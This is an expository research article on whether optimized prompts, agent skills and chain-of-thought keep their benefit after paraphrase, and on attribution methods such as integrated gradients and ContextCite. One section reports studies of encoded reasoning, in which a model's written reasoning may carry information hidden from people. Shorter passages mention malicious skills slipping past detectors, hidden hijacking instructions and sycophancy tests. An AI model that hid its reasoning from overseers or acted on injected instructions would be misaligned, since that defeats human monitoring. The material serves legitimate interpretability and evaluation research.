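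*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a program meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer matched the original. The program flagged a rewrite only if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60, and it missed all 56 changes of meaning because no altered instruction scored below 0.83. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" still gave a score of 0.96. The scores were worst at distinguishing faithful rewordings from instructions in which a quantity had changed or "must" had become "should".

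Raising the threshold would not solve this, because a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word while a reversal replaces only one. In Frias's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, compared with 6% for full rewordings. A stricter threshold would therefore tend to reject good paraphrases before reversals. The two best of nine embedding setups distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same amount of vocabulary with the original, but the test sets had only ten pairs of each kind.

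Before relying on any automatic check, researchers can test whether it catches deliberate errors in their own prompt, such as changed numbers and weakened requirements. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) suggests three other useful kinds of error: attaching a modifier to the wrong noun, swapping who does what to whom, and changing what a negation applies to.

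### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two statements that entail each other have the same meaning for practical purposes. Entailment in only one direction is not enough. In an example from Wahle, "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but not the reverse.

For instructions, the equivalent question is whether obeying either version always means obeying the other. If an agent can obey the original without obeying the paraphrase, the paraphrase has added or changed a requirement. If it can obey the paraphrase without obeying the original, the paraphrase has dropped or weakened one. The version of the accounting rule that calls the audited figures "preferable" fails only in the second way, because an agent could satisfy it and still break the original rule.

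Small entailment models do not seem reliable enough to check on their own whether a paraphrase preserves meaning. The one Frias tested ranked faithful rewordings above altered ones 83% of the time on one set of examples, but only 53% on a separately written set, which is close to chance.

A general language model can act as the judge instead, with instructions that name the likely errors. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rescore samples that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, and it rejected 1% to 2% of them. For the insulting sentences, they told the judge to look for softened or reversed opinions. This caught a paraphrase that changed a claim that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets" into one that they would benefit from "redirecting funds towards dolphins". It also caught one that changed a claim that eagles do minimal work into a claim that they steal from species that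 do minimal work.

An error rate that is acceptable for single sentences can be too high for a long prompt. If 2% of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, a 50-sentence prompt has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Many of the rejected samples had trivial faults, such as opening with "Sure!". Only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin insults had a confirmed shift in attitude, but at that rate a 50-sentence prompt still has a 14% chance of containing at least one such shift, not counting errors that both judges missed.

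### Checklists, human review and a second reader

A checklist is slower but covers every instruction.

1. Working only from the original, write one line for each claim, condition, number, exception and output rule.
2. Mark each line as kept, weakened, changed or missing in the paraphrase.
3. Go through the paraphrase sentence by sentence and note anything that the original does not contain.

For the accounting rule, the list would include the 5% threshold, the direction of the comparison ("more than"), and the requirements to use the audited table and to name the table used. Checking the paraphrase against this one list is better than having a model list the points of both texts and then match them, because two lists can differ even when the content is the same, as the test with invisible characters showed.

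People should review at least a sample of the paraphrases, and all of them if there are only a few. Paraphrases with technical terms may need an expert reviewer. GPT-4o-mini accepted one paraphrase that changed a "transmission line" to a "directional line", which is fluent but wrong. The reviewers should finish before anyone scores the paraphrases on the task, because they may be tempted to call a paraphrase unfaithful if they know it lowered the score. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) required at least four of five reviewers, who had not seen any model's answers, to agree on each test scenario. The same rule would suit paraphrases.

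In the last check, which is functional, a second reader answers questions about either the original or the paraphrase. This reader is a model that played no part in the search or the paraphrasing. For the accounting rule, one question could be "The tables differ by 6%. May the agent use the unaudited one?" The reader should answer no when given the original or the faithful paraphrase, and yes when given the version that only states a preference. Duan and colleagues used similar questions to find out how much of a passage survived in its garbled version.

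The second reader can also attempt the task. If the paraphrase still helps the second reader but no longer helps the original one, the content probably survived and the original reader depended on the wording. If it no longer helps either, the paraphrase more likely lost content, although both models may depend on the same quirk of the original wording.

### Several paraphrasers and a positive control

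Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, compared eleven paraphrasers. They had found that language models consistently prefer to cite some papers over others, even with the real authors, dates and citation counts hidden. The models may have recognized the wording of well-known abstracts from their training data. To test this, the researchers had each paraphraser reword the titles and abstracts of all 120 papers. GPT-5 mini then repeated the original task with each reworded set, writing 120 short pieces that each cited at most 10 of 30 papers.

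The researchers required an average five-word overlap of at most 5%, a length within 15% of the original, and a correlation above 0.95 on an index of the papers' content. Only four of the eleven paraphrasers met all three requirements. The last column shows the noise-corrected correlation between GPT-5 mini's preferences and its original ones.

| Paraphrasers | Five-word overlap | Content index correlation | Length change | Match with original preferences |
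|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that met every requirement | 1.5% to 4.5% | 0.96 to 0.98 | −8% to +3% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Three that narrowly missed one | 1.0% to 5.6% | 0.95 to 0.98 | −4% to 0% | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Two that copied too much | 13.7% and 14.8% | 0.98 | −8% and −3% | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Two that summarized | 1.2% and 1.3% | 0.93 | −19% and −15% | 0.92 and 0.93 |

The preferences hardly changed, so they seem to depend on what the abstracts say. The four valid paraphrasers, which came from three companies, led to nearly the same preferences as one another (0.95 to 0.99), so no single paraphraser's style explains the result. The amount of rewording still varied by paper. One paraphraser had an average overlap of 4.0%, but 27% for its least-changed paper.

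Every paraphrase kept some of the original wording, so Alemohammad and colleagues extrapolated the trend to zero overlap and estimated a match of 0.96. A straight line through the published figures gives the same value without the two summarizers and 0.95 with them. For an optimized prompt, one could similarly plot retained gain against overlap for several paraphrasers and extrapolate to zero, but the estimate will be rough with only a few paraphrasers.

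The two summarizers served as an unplanned positive control, since they changed the content and so should have changed the result. The match did fall, but this is hard to interpret because the summaries also had almost the lowest overlap with the original wording, which may have contributed. The content index only counts keywords such as "teacher" and "distill", so it can detect a missing topic but not a reversed claim. This would make it a poor check for instructions.

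A planned positive control changes one important piece of content and keeps the rest of the paraphrase. Li and colleagues did this with models' written reasoning about emergencies. The models often chose to help a person or animal in little danger before saving an object at greater risk. When the researchers removed from the reasoning the principle that living beings come before property, three Qwen models made this choice 10 to 15 points less often. Paraphrasing the principle did not have this effect. In *SkillScreen*, rewording every sentence changed the share of malicious skills detected by at most one point. Moving the commands into separate files and describing them only vaguely made the detectors miss 23 to 72 more of the 200 skills, depending on the detector and its threshold.

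For an optimized prompt, the altered version could reverse the rule that seems most useful. If reversing it lowers the score but the faithful paraphrases do not, the experiment could detect a relevant loss of content. If neither lowers the score, the rule may not matter for these tasks, or the experiment may be too small to tell.

### Text with no clear paraphrase

None of these checks works on a string like AutoPrompt's "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It contains no claim or instruction, so it has no agreed meaning for a paraphrase to keep. A model asked to reword it will guess what the string was for. If the gain disappears after the rewording, the guess may have been wrong.

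There are several things to test instead:

- **Readable fragments.** Many garbled prompts contain some ordinary language, such as "No extra text" in the gibberish from *Spurious Prompts*. Researchers can paraphrase these parts and leave the rest alone.
- **Related words.** Replacing a token with a word of similar meaning, and separately with unrelated words of similar frequency, shows whether its ordinary meaning matters. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, "Irish" could replace "Ireland" in this way.
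- **A readable substitute.** A model can look at the reader's responses and propose a fluent instruction that might produce them, as GPT-4 did in *Prompts have evil twins*. If this instruction gives the same gain, the benefit does not require gibberish. If it does not, the model may have missed the relevant instruction.
- **Arbitrary gibberish.** Random strings of the same length, which no search has selected, show whether any odd text has the same effect.

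A garbled text made from a known passage is easier to test, because the passage provides the meaning to compare against. The reader's behavior is the only reference for gibberish found only by rewarding a score.

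## What paraphrase experiments have found

To interpret what paraphrasing does to optimized text, it helps to know how much rewording changes scores with ordinary prompts.

### Rewording ordinary prompts

In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to reword the instructions for 120 tasks in 26 ways, such as changing the vocabulary, the grammar or the form of a verb. They then tested five open models on 200 examples of each task with every version of the instructions. Over these 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example, the median improvement from rewording was 1.16% and the median loss was 0.87%.

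Some individual effects were much larger. Changing word forms in summarization prompts raised the scores of Command R+, the largest model, by 23.6% but lowered those of Llama 3 8B by 16.4%. Choosing the best wording for each task would have raised Llama 3 8B's score by 21.1%, though part of that gain is a selection effect, because the best wording is the one with the highest of more than two dozen scores on the same examples.

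Some of the rewordings also changed the instructions. One published example turns "should" into "must". Another changes the task from determining how people feel about a text to deciding whether its sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The new version lists the permitted answers, which would probably help any model.

In tests by Hua and colleagues, every model's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points across templates when a language model judged the answers.

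Scores on alignment evaluations, which test models for behavior such as dishonesty, change less predictably with rewording. A small experiment in 2026 tested 14 models on 26 kinds of variation of seven prompts from three such evaluations. On the evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, nearly every model's score changed more across variations of a prompt than across repeats of the same prompt. The evidence was weaker for honesty and persuasion, and more capable models' scores were not clearly more stable. The most consistent effect was that models were more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical, but that framing changes a prompt more than a paraphrase should.

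### Rewriting expert skills

Skill documents are closer to optimized text, since they are written to raise an agent's success rate. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* tests how well expert-written skills work after being rewritten with the intent of preserving their content. It uses 30 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skills with each task and checks the results automatically.

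1. The researchers condensed the tasks' 88 skill documents into "content ledgers", which list the procedures and constraints to keep.
2. They produced four new versions from each ledger: general principles, a procedure with decision points, a similar procedure with one worked example, and a detailed checklist.
3. They checked each version's structure and style, whether it covered the essential content, and whether it added anything unsupported.
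4. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash attempted every task five times with each version, with the original skills and with no skill, for a total of 1,800 runs.

The table gives the share of attempts that passed, and the retained gain (R) calculated from these shares with no skill as the baseline.

| Skill | GPT-5.5: passed | GPT-5.5: R | DeepSeek: passed | DeepSeek: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 0 | 26.0% | 0 |
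| Original | 67.3% | 1 | 50.7% | 1 |
| Principles | 58.0% | 0.74 | 52.0% | 1.05 |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 0.83 | 44.0% | 0.73 |
| Procedure with example | 62.0% | 0.85 | 45.3% | 0.78 |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 0.76 | 45.3% | 0.78 |

The original skills raised scores by 36.0 points with GPT-5.5 and 24.7 with DeepSeek. Every rewrite kept most of that gain, and all eight were clearly better than no skill.

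It is less clear whether the rewrites lost anything. Seven of the eight scored 5.3 to 9.3 points below the originals, but the 95% interval for each difference includes zero. The agreement among the seven is weaker evidence than it seems because the four comparisons for each model share one score for the original skills, so if luck raised that score, all four rewrites would look worse. The researchers estimate that their main comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points, so the experiment could easily miss a loss of a fifth of the gain.

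The four versions differ from the originals in level of detail, and possibly in length, order, terminology and emphasis, so none is a plain paraphrase, and a loss could come from any of these differences. Comparing the two procedure versions comes closest to a pure test of wording, since both were meant to have the same level of detail and they differ mainly in the added example. Their scores differed by only 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.3 for DeepSeek, but the intervals for these differences extend 5 to 9 points on either side of zero.

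Experts wrote the original skills, and no search selected them for their effect on these two models, so their wording is unlikely to contain quirks that suit one model. The results are more useful as a baseline for optimized skills. If an optimized skill kept far less than three quarters of its gain after a similar rewrite, that would be reason to suspect the search had made it depend on its wording.

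### Rewording a model's own reasoning

Researchers have also paraphrased a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, to test whether the reasoning helps because of what it states or because its phrasing contains information that people cannot see. The second possibility, called encoded reasoning, is similar to an optimized prompt helping because of a quirk in its wording.

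In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early paraphrase test with a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model reworded the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and each time the chat model continued from the reworded part. The researchers withheld the question from the paraphraser so that it would not steer the reasoning toward the right answer. They did not reword the whole text at once because the last sentences usually state the answer, which a paraphrase would keep.

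Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost all the tasks, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to explain the benefit. But on most of the tasks, there was little benefit for the paraphrase to remove. Reasoning raised accuracy by 15.3 points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but changed it by less than 5 points on each of the other seven tasks, and lowered it on one of them. The strongest evidence therefore comes from AQuA alone. The chat model also wrote the rest of the reasoning in its own words, so it could have reintroduced any code that the paraphrase removed.

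Encoded reasoning is a greater concern in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, because this training can reward right answers however the model words its reasoning. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tests for it in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning by this model, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Copies trained to leave the reasoning empty, or to count to 3,000 instead, did poorly, so the task required reasoning.

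The paraphrases were not always faithful. In one published example, the model correctly finds that csc 330° is −2 and decides to double-check, but the paraphrase says "This is wrong." Accuracy therefore survived some changes in meaning as well as wording. The test shows that a model can learn to reason well from paraphrases, but not that a model with fixed parameters can use them equally well.

The researchers preferred fine-tuning because paraphrasing the model's reasoning as it was written seemed to distract the model. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that asking the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. Paraphrase tests can include a similar control that reproduces side effects of the edit, such as a new layout, without changing the words.

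von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did find a loss. They edited the partly finished reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine had solved, and had each model continue from the edited text. The models usually recovered, even from random characters and false statements. But paraphrasing lowered their accuracy and made their reasoning shorter. The paraphraser tended to remove expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to prompt models to look for mistakes.

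Von Recum and colleagues checked samples of the paraphrases by hand and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent to the originals. A phrase can therefore seem like filler to someone checking for meaning and still affect what the model does next. Claude's paraphrased reasoning kept the doubt and sometimes exaggerated it. This may be one reason paraphrasing did not reduce Claude's accuracy, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

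The evidence for current models is mixed. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that paraphrasing can moderately degrade reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's system card for its Mythos model suggests reasoning can survive paraphrase if the model gets additional training.

An unchanged score after paraphrasing can also mean that the model did not need the reasoning. To check for this, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine paraphrasing with two controls, one with no reasoning and one with irrelevant reasoning. The equivalent controls for optimized text are a no-text baseline and a placebo.

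Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared wordings without a paraphraser by sampling each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and pairing shorter and longer responses that followed the same plan. For models trained independently to reason, the extra words made essentially no difference to accuracy. A prompt search may offer similar pairs, free of a paraphraser's style or errors, since its candidates can include two prompts that state the same rules in different words.

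### Tests on optimized text

Few researchers have paraphrased text optimized for a model with fixed parameters and reported how much of the gain remained. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* comes closest, but its training changed the agents' parameters as well as their skills. The reworded skills kept between 7% and 86% of their gain.

The expert skills in SkillsBench kept 73% to 105% of their gain, even after rewrites that changed more than the wording. The difference would make sense if training a model and its skills together makes the model more dependent on exact wording. But it is weak evidence for this, because the tasks, models and rewrites all differed.

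Several other studies come close to a direct test:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) paraphrases the instructions that tell an optimizer how to improve a prompt. The results stayed stable, but this tests the search and not the wording of the prompts it produces.
- Han and Kim cite a 2024 benchmark on which optimized prompts did notably worse when the task inputs changed. The prompts themselves stayed the same.
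- *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* estimates the effect of phrases that an optimizer inserted. Phrases such as "briefly" and "avoid" went with an 8.3-point worse change in accuracy on logic tasks. But inserting such a phrase adds an instruction, so the result could come from content or wording.
- GPT-4's readable alternatives to evil twins were guesses based on a model's responses, so they were not paraphrases of the optimized strings.

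Some optimizers, such as TARE, test paraphrases during the search to choose a prompt, but these tests do not explain why the finished prompt works.

### Explaining a lost gain

If paraphrasing an optimized prompt removes most of its gain, the gain may have depended on a quirk of the exact wording. Before accepting this explanation, researchers need to check that the paraphrase preserved the content and that the drop is larger than rewording an ordinary prompt would cause.

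*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* gives the clearest evidence that rewriting can damage content. Six models each rewrote expert skills 30 times in succession. They were told to find problems and improve the text, but got no feedback on the results. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite lowered the pass rate by an average of 7.1 points, and all 30 lowered it by 14.6. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy was 81.1% with no skill, 89.7% with the original skills and 78.7% after 30 rewrites, so the retained share of the original gain was −0.28.

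To find out what had gone missing, the researchers had each model write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the expert's statements that appeared in all ten of these skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The researchers then put lost statements back into the rewritten SkillsBench skills:

| Version of the skills | Average pass rate |
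|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% |
| Restored: lost statements found in at least one of the model's own skills | 30.1% |
| Restored: lost statements found in none of them | 34.5% |
| Restored: all lost statements | 35.8% |

Both groups of statements were restored in the expert's exact words, but those the models had not written themselves helped about twice as much. This suggests that the missing information mattered, though restoring the statements also restored the original wording. A stricter test would restore each lost statement in new words. The missing content would be the cause if the gain returned, and the wording would be the more likely cause if the gain returned only with the original words.

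Content can disappear even when researchers try to protect it. The SkillsBench rewrites based on content ledgers averaged 7.3 points below the originals for GPT-5.5 and 4.0 points below for DeepSeek. A single uncontrolled rewrite lowered scores by about as much in the other study, so the ledger versions may have lost content despite the checks. Paraphrasing can also change the content of single sentences. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, a manual check found that some paraphrases of science questions had added or left out information.

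Paraphrasing a comparable hand-written prompt gives an estimate of how much rewording ordinarily lowers performance. Results from Wahle and colleagues and from Hua and colleagues suggest that losses of a point or two are common, so losses that small should not count as evidence that optimized text relies on a quirk of the model.

An edit can also make the model produce invalid output. *Brittlebench* (2026) gives an example in which stray spaces inside the words of a programming prompt reappeared in the model's code. The logic was right, but the code failed its tests. A paraphraser that renamed a variable or an output field could have a similar effect.

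A quirk of the model is the most likely explanation if faithful rewordings from several paraphrasers all lose the gain, the outputs remain valid, and a hand-written prompt loses much less when paraphrased the same way. Even then, the important phrase may have a function that the check for preserved meaning missed, as "wait" seems to have in written reasoning.

### What a retained gain can show

If a text keeps its gain after paraphrasing, those particular rewordings preserved whatever helped this model on these tasks, which may be only a small part of the text. In one case from *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026), a rewritten skill kept its full score at 10.7% of its original length. A paraphrase could presumably have garbled much of the original without lowering the score, so a retained gain does not prove that the paraphrase was faithful.

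It also does not show that the text teaches anything about the task, because a faithful paraphrase would keep output rules like those Giummarra and colleagues found in GEPA's mathematics prompt.

Even if one paraphrase works, another might fail. *What Should a Skill Remember?* also describes a rewritten skill for an industrial control task that kept the main algorithm but shortened the mathematical background. The agent failed with this version, apparently because it needed the background to design a stable controller. A test that includes only rewordings that keep such a passage will not reveal that the gain depends on it.

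## Gradient-based attribution and its checks

Paraphrasing a whole prompt can show that its gain depends on wording, but not which words are responsible. Attribution methods assign each token in the text a share of the model's output. Gradient-based methods compute these shares from the model's derivatives, so they don't need a separate edited text for every token.

### The quantity to divide

A task score is usually 0 or 1, which gives no useful gradient. The usual substitute is the log-probability of the correct answer. For an optimized text z and a baseline text b, the quantity to divide is the average difference over N tasks:

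G = (1/N) Σ [log P(aⱼ | z, qⱼ) − log P(aⱼ | b, qⱼ)]

Here qⱼ is a task and aⱼ is its correct answer. The probability of a single output is a poor substitute for this average, because the output may be wrong and because a token that makes the reader more likely to write "Paris" may help with only one question.

G can also differ from the gain in accuracy. Raising the probability of one correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the sum, although the reader will still almost always fail that task. Raising another answer from 40% to 60% adds only 0.4. It is therefore worth checking that accuracy also rose before attributing G to anything.

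The calculation is harder when the reader reasons at length before answering. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning r that the reader might write:

P(a | z, q) = Σ P(r | z, q) · P(a | z, q, r)

There are far too many possible chains of reasoning to add up. The usual workaround is to save one response and measure the probability the reader assigns to it with and without the text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole response this way, including the reasoning.

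Scoring only the final answer would miss most of the text's influence, because once the answer appears in the saved reasoning, the reader will repeat it regardless of the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. On two datasets, this improved five attribution methods' deletion-test results by an average of 11%.

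Scoring a saved response also biases the comparison toward the prompt that produced it. Even if the optimized prompt and the baseline lead to equal accuracy, correct responses generated with the optimized prompt will on average be more probable under that prompt, because they share its style. Correct responses generated with the baseline have the opposite bias. For each task, the average difference in log-probability overestimates the log of the ratio between the two success rates on the first set of responses and underestimates it on the second. Scoring both sets shows how much the choice of response matters.

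### Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients

Let x be all the numbers in the embeddings of the text's tokens, x' a baseline with the same shape, and F(x) the average log-probability of the correct answers. For a small change, calculus gives

F(x) − F(x') ≈ Σ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Each term is the contribution of one number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these terms. If the baseline is all zeros, each term is the gradient times the input, which gives the method its name.

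The approximation can fail because replacing a whole text is a large change. In the earlier example of two redundant tokens, F = min(a + b, 1) with both present, a slight change to a or b leaves F at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, so gradient-times-input, like leave-one-out, gives both tokens a score of zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

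IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a and b both equal α and F = min(2α, 1). The gradient for each token is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each token's attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the full benefit. The scores always add up to the full benefit because, by the chain rule, the sum of the terms (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes along the line. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x'). Researchers can therefore add token scores to get a score for a sentence or a section.

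More than one way of dividing a function's value among its inputs can add up correctly. For F = min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole value to a, because a is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Several sets of axioms single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set assumes a class of methods and a path in advance.

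Programs approximate the integral by averaging gradients at points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of F(x) − F(x'), and they recommend checking this each time. With 100 points and 200 tasks, the method needs 20,000 forward and backward passes, whereas leave-one-out needs 200,000 model calls for a 1,000-token document.

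The extra passes may not always be worthwhile. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients for finding the important steps in a model's reasoning. All three gave similar results, and integrated gradients was slightly better but needed much more computation. However, the comparison used only five points on the line, which may have been too few to show the full advantage of integrated gradients.

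### Choosing a baseline for the embeddings

The scores explain the difference between x and x', so their meaning depends on x'. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using all-zero embeddings as x', arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. But no real token has an all-zero embedding, so F(x') is not the reader's performance with any actual prompt.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a natural baseline, its mask token, which has come to represent missing information because the model learned by filling in masked tokens. Ordinary left-to-right models have no equivalent, and zero or padding embeddings are unfamiliar inputs to them. Researchers still use these embeddings as baselines, and *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), for example, suggests a padding token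 as the typical choice.

For optimized text, a placebo with the same number of tokens is a more meaningful baseline. The scores then add up to the difference in log-probability between the optimized text and the placebo. With several placebos, the averaged scores add up to F(x) minus the average of F over the placebos, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows for random baselines in general. Any token that is the same in both texts at the same position gets a score of zero, so you can't use a placebo that keeps the headings in place to test whether the headings matter.

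Even with a placebo, the points along the line are mixtures of two texts and unfamiliar to the reader. DeltaTrace avoids these mixtures by comparing only two complete runs, one with the original tokens and one with those tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. For each operation inside the network, it divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input, whereas ordinary gradients use the slope at a single point. In the redundancy example, a + b rises from 0 to 2 while F rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5 and each token again gets 0.5. When two changing quantities are multiplied, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally.

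DeltaTrace's scores add up exactly, and the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per response. Sundararajan and colleagues object to an older method of this type because it can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function through different internal operations. The objection presumably applies to DeltaTrace too.

### Learning from random deletions

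ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, needs no gradients. It explains a response to a document as follows.

1. Divide the document into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random half of the pieces, on average, and record the probability of the original response. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability, on a log-odds scale, from which pieces were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero.
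4. Use each piece's weight as its score.

The zeros reduce the number of deletions the method needs, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a document with 98 sentences. For an optimized prompt, the pieces would be its instructions, and the response probability would be averaged over tasks. Using 64 deletions and 200 tasks would take 12,800 forward passes.

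A linear model's errors can reveal interactions that the model cannot represent. If two instructions are redundant, the value is 0 with neither and 1 with either or both. A least-squares fit gives each a weight of 0.5 and predicts 1.25 for both together, which is too high. If the instructions work only together, each again gets 0.5, but the prediction for both is 0.75, which is too low. The weights are the same in both cases, but comparing the model's predictions with results for new deletions can distinguish them.

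Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on question answering and news summaries. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and semantic similarity. They did not test integrated gradients, so the results do not show whether ContextCite is better than that method.

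In another test, the documents contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model's response, some handwritten and others generated by an optimizer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential piece over 95% of the time for both kinds. It can therefore locate a powerful optimized string, though its score does not show why the string works.

### Learning from attention

Attribution from attention weights takes less computation because the model already produces them. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens and draws more information from those with higher weights. The average weight over all heads predicted the effects of deletions nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B, but much worse for Phi-3-mini.

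AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), instead learns a weight for each attention head. It scores a piece of text by the weighted sum of the attention that the piece receives from every head. To learn the weights, the researchers made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples, which took about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass.

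AT2 did about as well as fitting a new linear model for each example using many deletions, and better than average attention or gradient size. This held for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small DeepSeek reasoning model. AT2 worked about as well when its training examples came from a general dataset as when they came from the task being tested.

The tests of AT2 mostly use documents that contain an answer. An attention head that is good at finding a football score in a passage may not be useful for measuring the influence of an instruction such as "give exact values", which can affect every step of a response. Before using AT2 on optimized prompts, it would be sensible to check that its scores predict the effects of deleting instructions.

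### Comparisons on current models

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods with Qwen3-8B as the reader. The table shows their results for 48 HotpotQA questions. To compute the deletion score, they masked tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the response's remaining log-probability. A lower score is better. The last column shows how often a method found every sentence needed for the answer while selecting at most 30% of the text.

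| Method | How it works | Deletion score | All evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | Compares two complete runs | 0.028 | 41 of 48 |
| FlashTrace | Traces importance back through the response | 0.033 | 36 of 48 |
| Information Flow Routes | Traces influential computations | 0.075 | 41 of 48 |
| Context length probing | Varies how much earlier text is visible | 0.101 | 31 of 48 |
| Perturbation | Alters tokens and rescores | 0.133 | 17 of 48 |
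| ReAGent | Replaces tokens with likely alternatives | 0.145 | 17 of 48 |
| AttnLRP | Passes relevance backward through the layers | 0.155 | 42 of 48 |

AttnLRP found the evidence most often but had the worst deletion score. This may be because the deletion test ranks single tokens, while the evidence test adds up token scores for each sentence. A method can therefore find the right sentence and still rank its words badly. For a long prompt, total scores for each instruction may be more reliable than token scores.

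DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 sets of tasks. The deletion test favors it somewhat, because both use the same end-of-text marker, the test to mask tokens and DeltaTrace as its baseline. DeltaTrace also did well on the evidence test, which has no such overlap. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it found all the evidence for 46 of the 48 questions, compared with 28 for FlashTrace.

No type of attribution method is best in every setting. *ICE* (2026) tested gradient and attention scores on seven models in six languages. For LFM2 in French, gradient scores were more faithful to the model's behavior than attention scores (73.4% versus 59.6%), but for a Qwen model in German, attention scores were slightly more faithful (82.7% versus 80.4%). The results also depended on how the researchers removed tokens.

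Existing attribution methods also fail when the context overlaps with knowledge stored in the model's parameters, according to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). Optimized prompts often repeat such knowledge, including general advice that any capable model has learned.

### Checking the scores

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished flaws in an attribution method from flaws in the model or misleading effects of deletion. Experiments can still show whether the attribution scores are useful for a particular prompt.

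The basic check is to delete the highest-scoring tokens and compare the loss with that from random deletions:

1. Compute the scores on one set of tasks and select, for example, the top 10% of tokens.
2. Delete them and measure the reader's accuracy on fresh tasks.
3. Do the same for at least 20 random selections of equal size. Match punctuation with punctuation and adjacent tokens with adjacent tokens, so that the gaps are equally unnatural.
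4. Delete the lowest-scoring tokens too. Their loss should be smaller than the random average.

Step 2 uses accuracy because a method can predict log-probability well and still miss the tokens that make answers right or wrong.

Another check is to repeat the attribution with several baselines, such as zeros, the average token embedding and three placebos. If an instruction ranks near the top with all of them, its importance doesn't come from one odd baseline. If its score is positive with one baseline and negative with another, neither score is very reliable.

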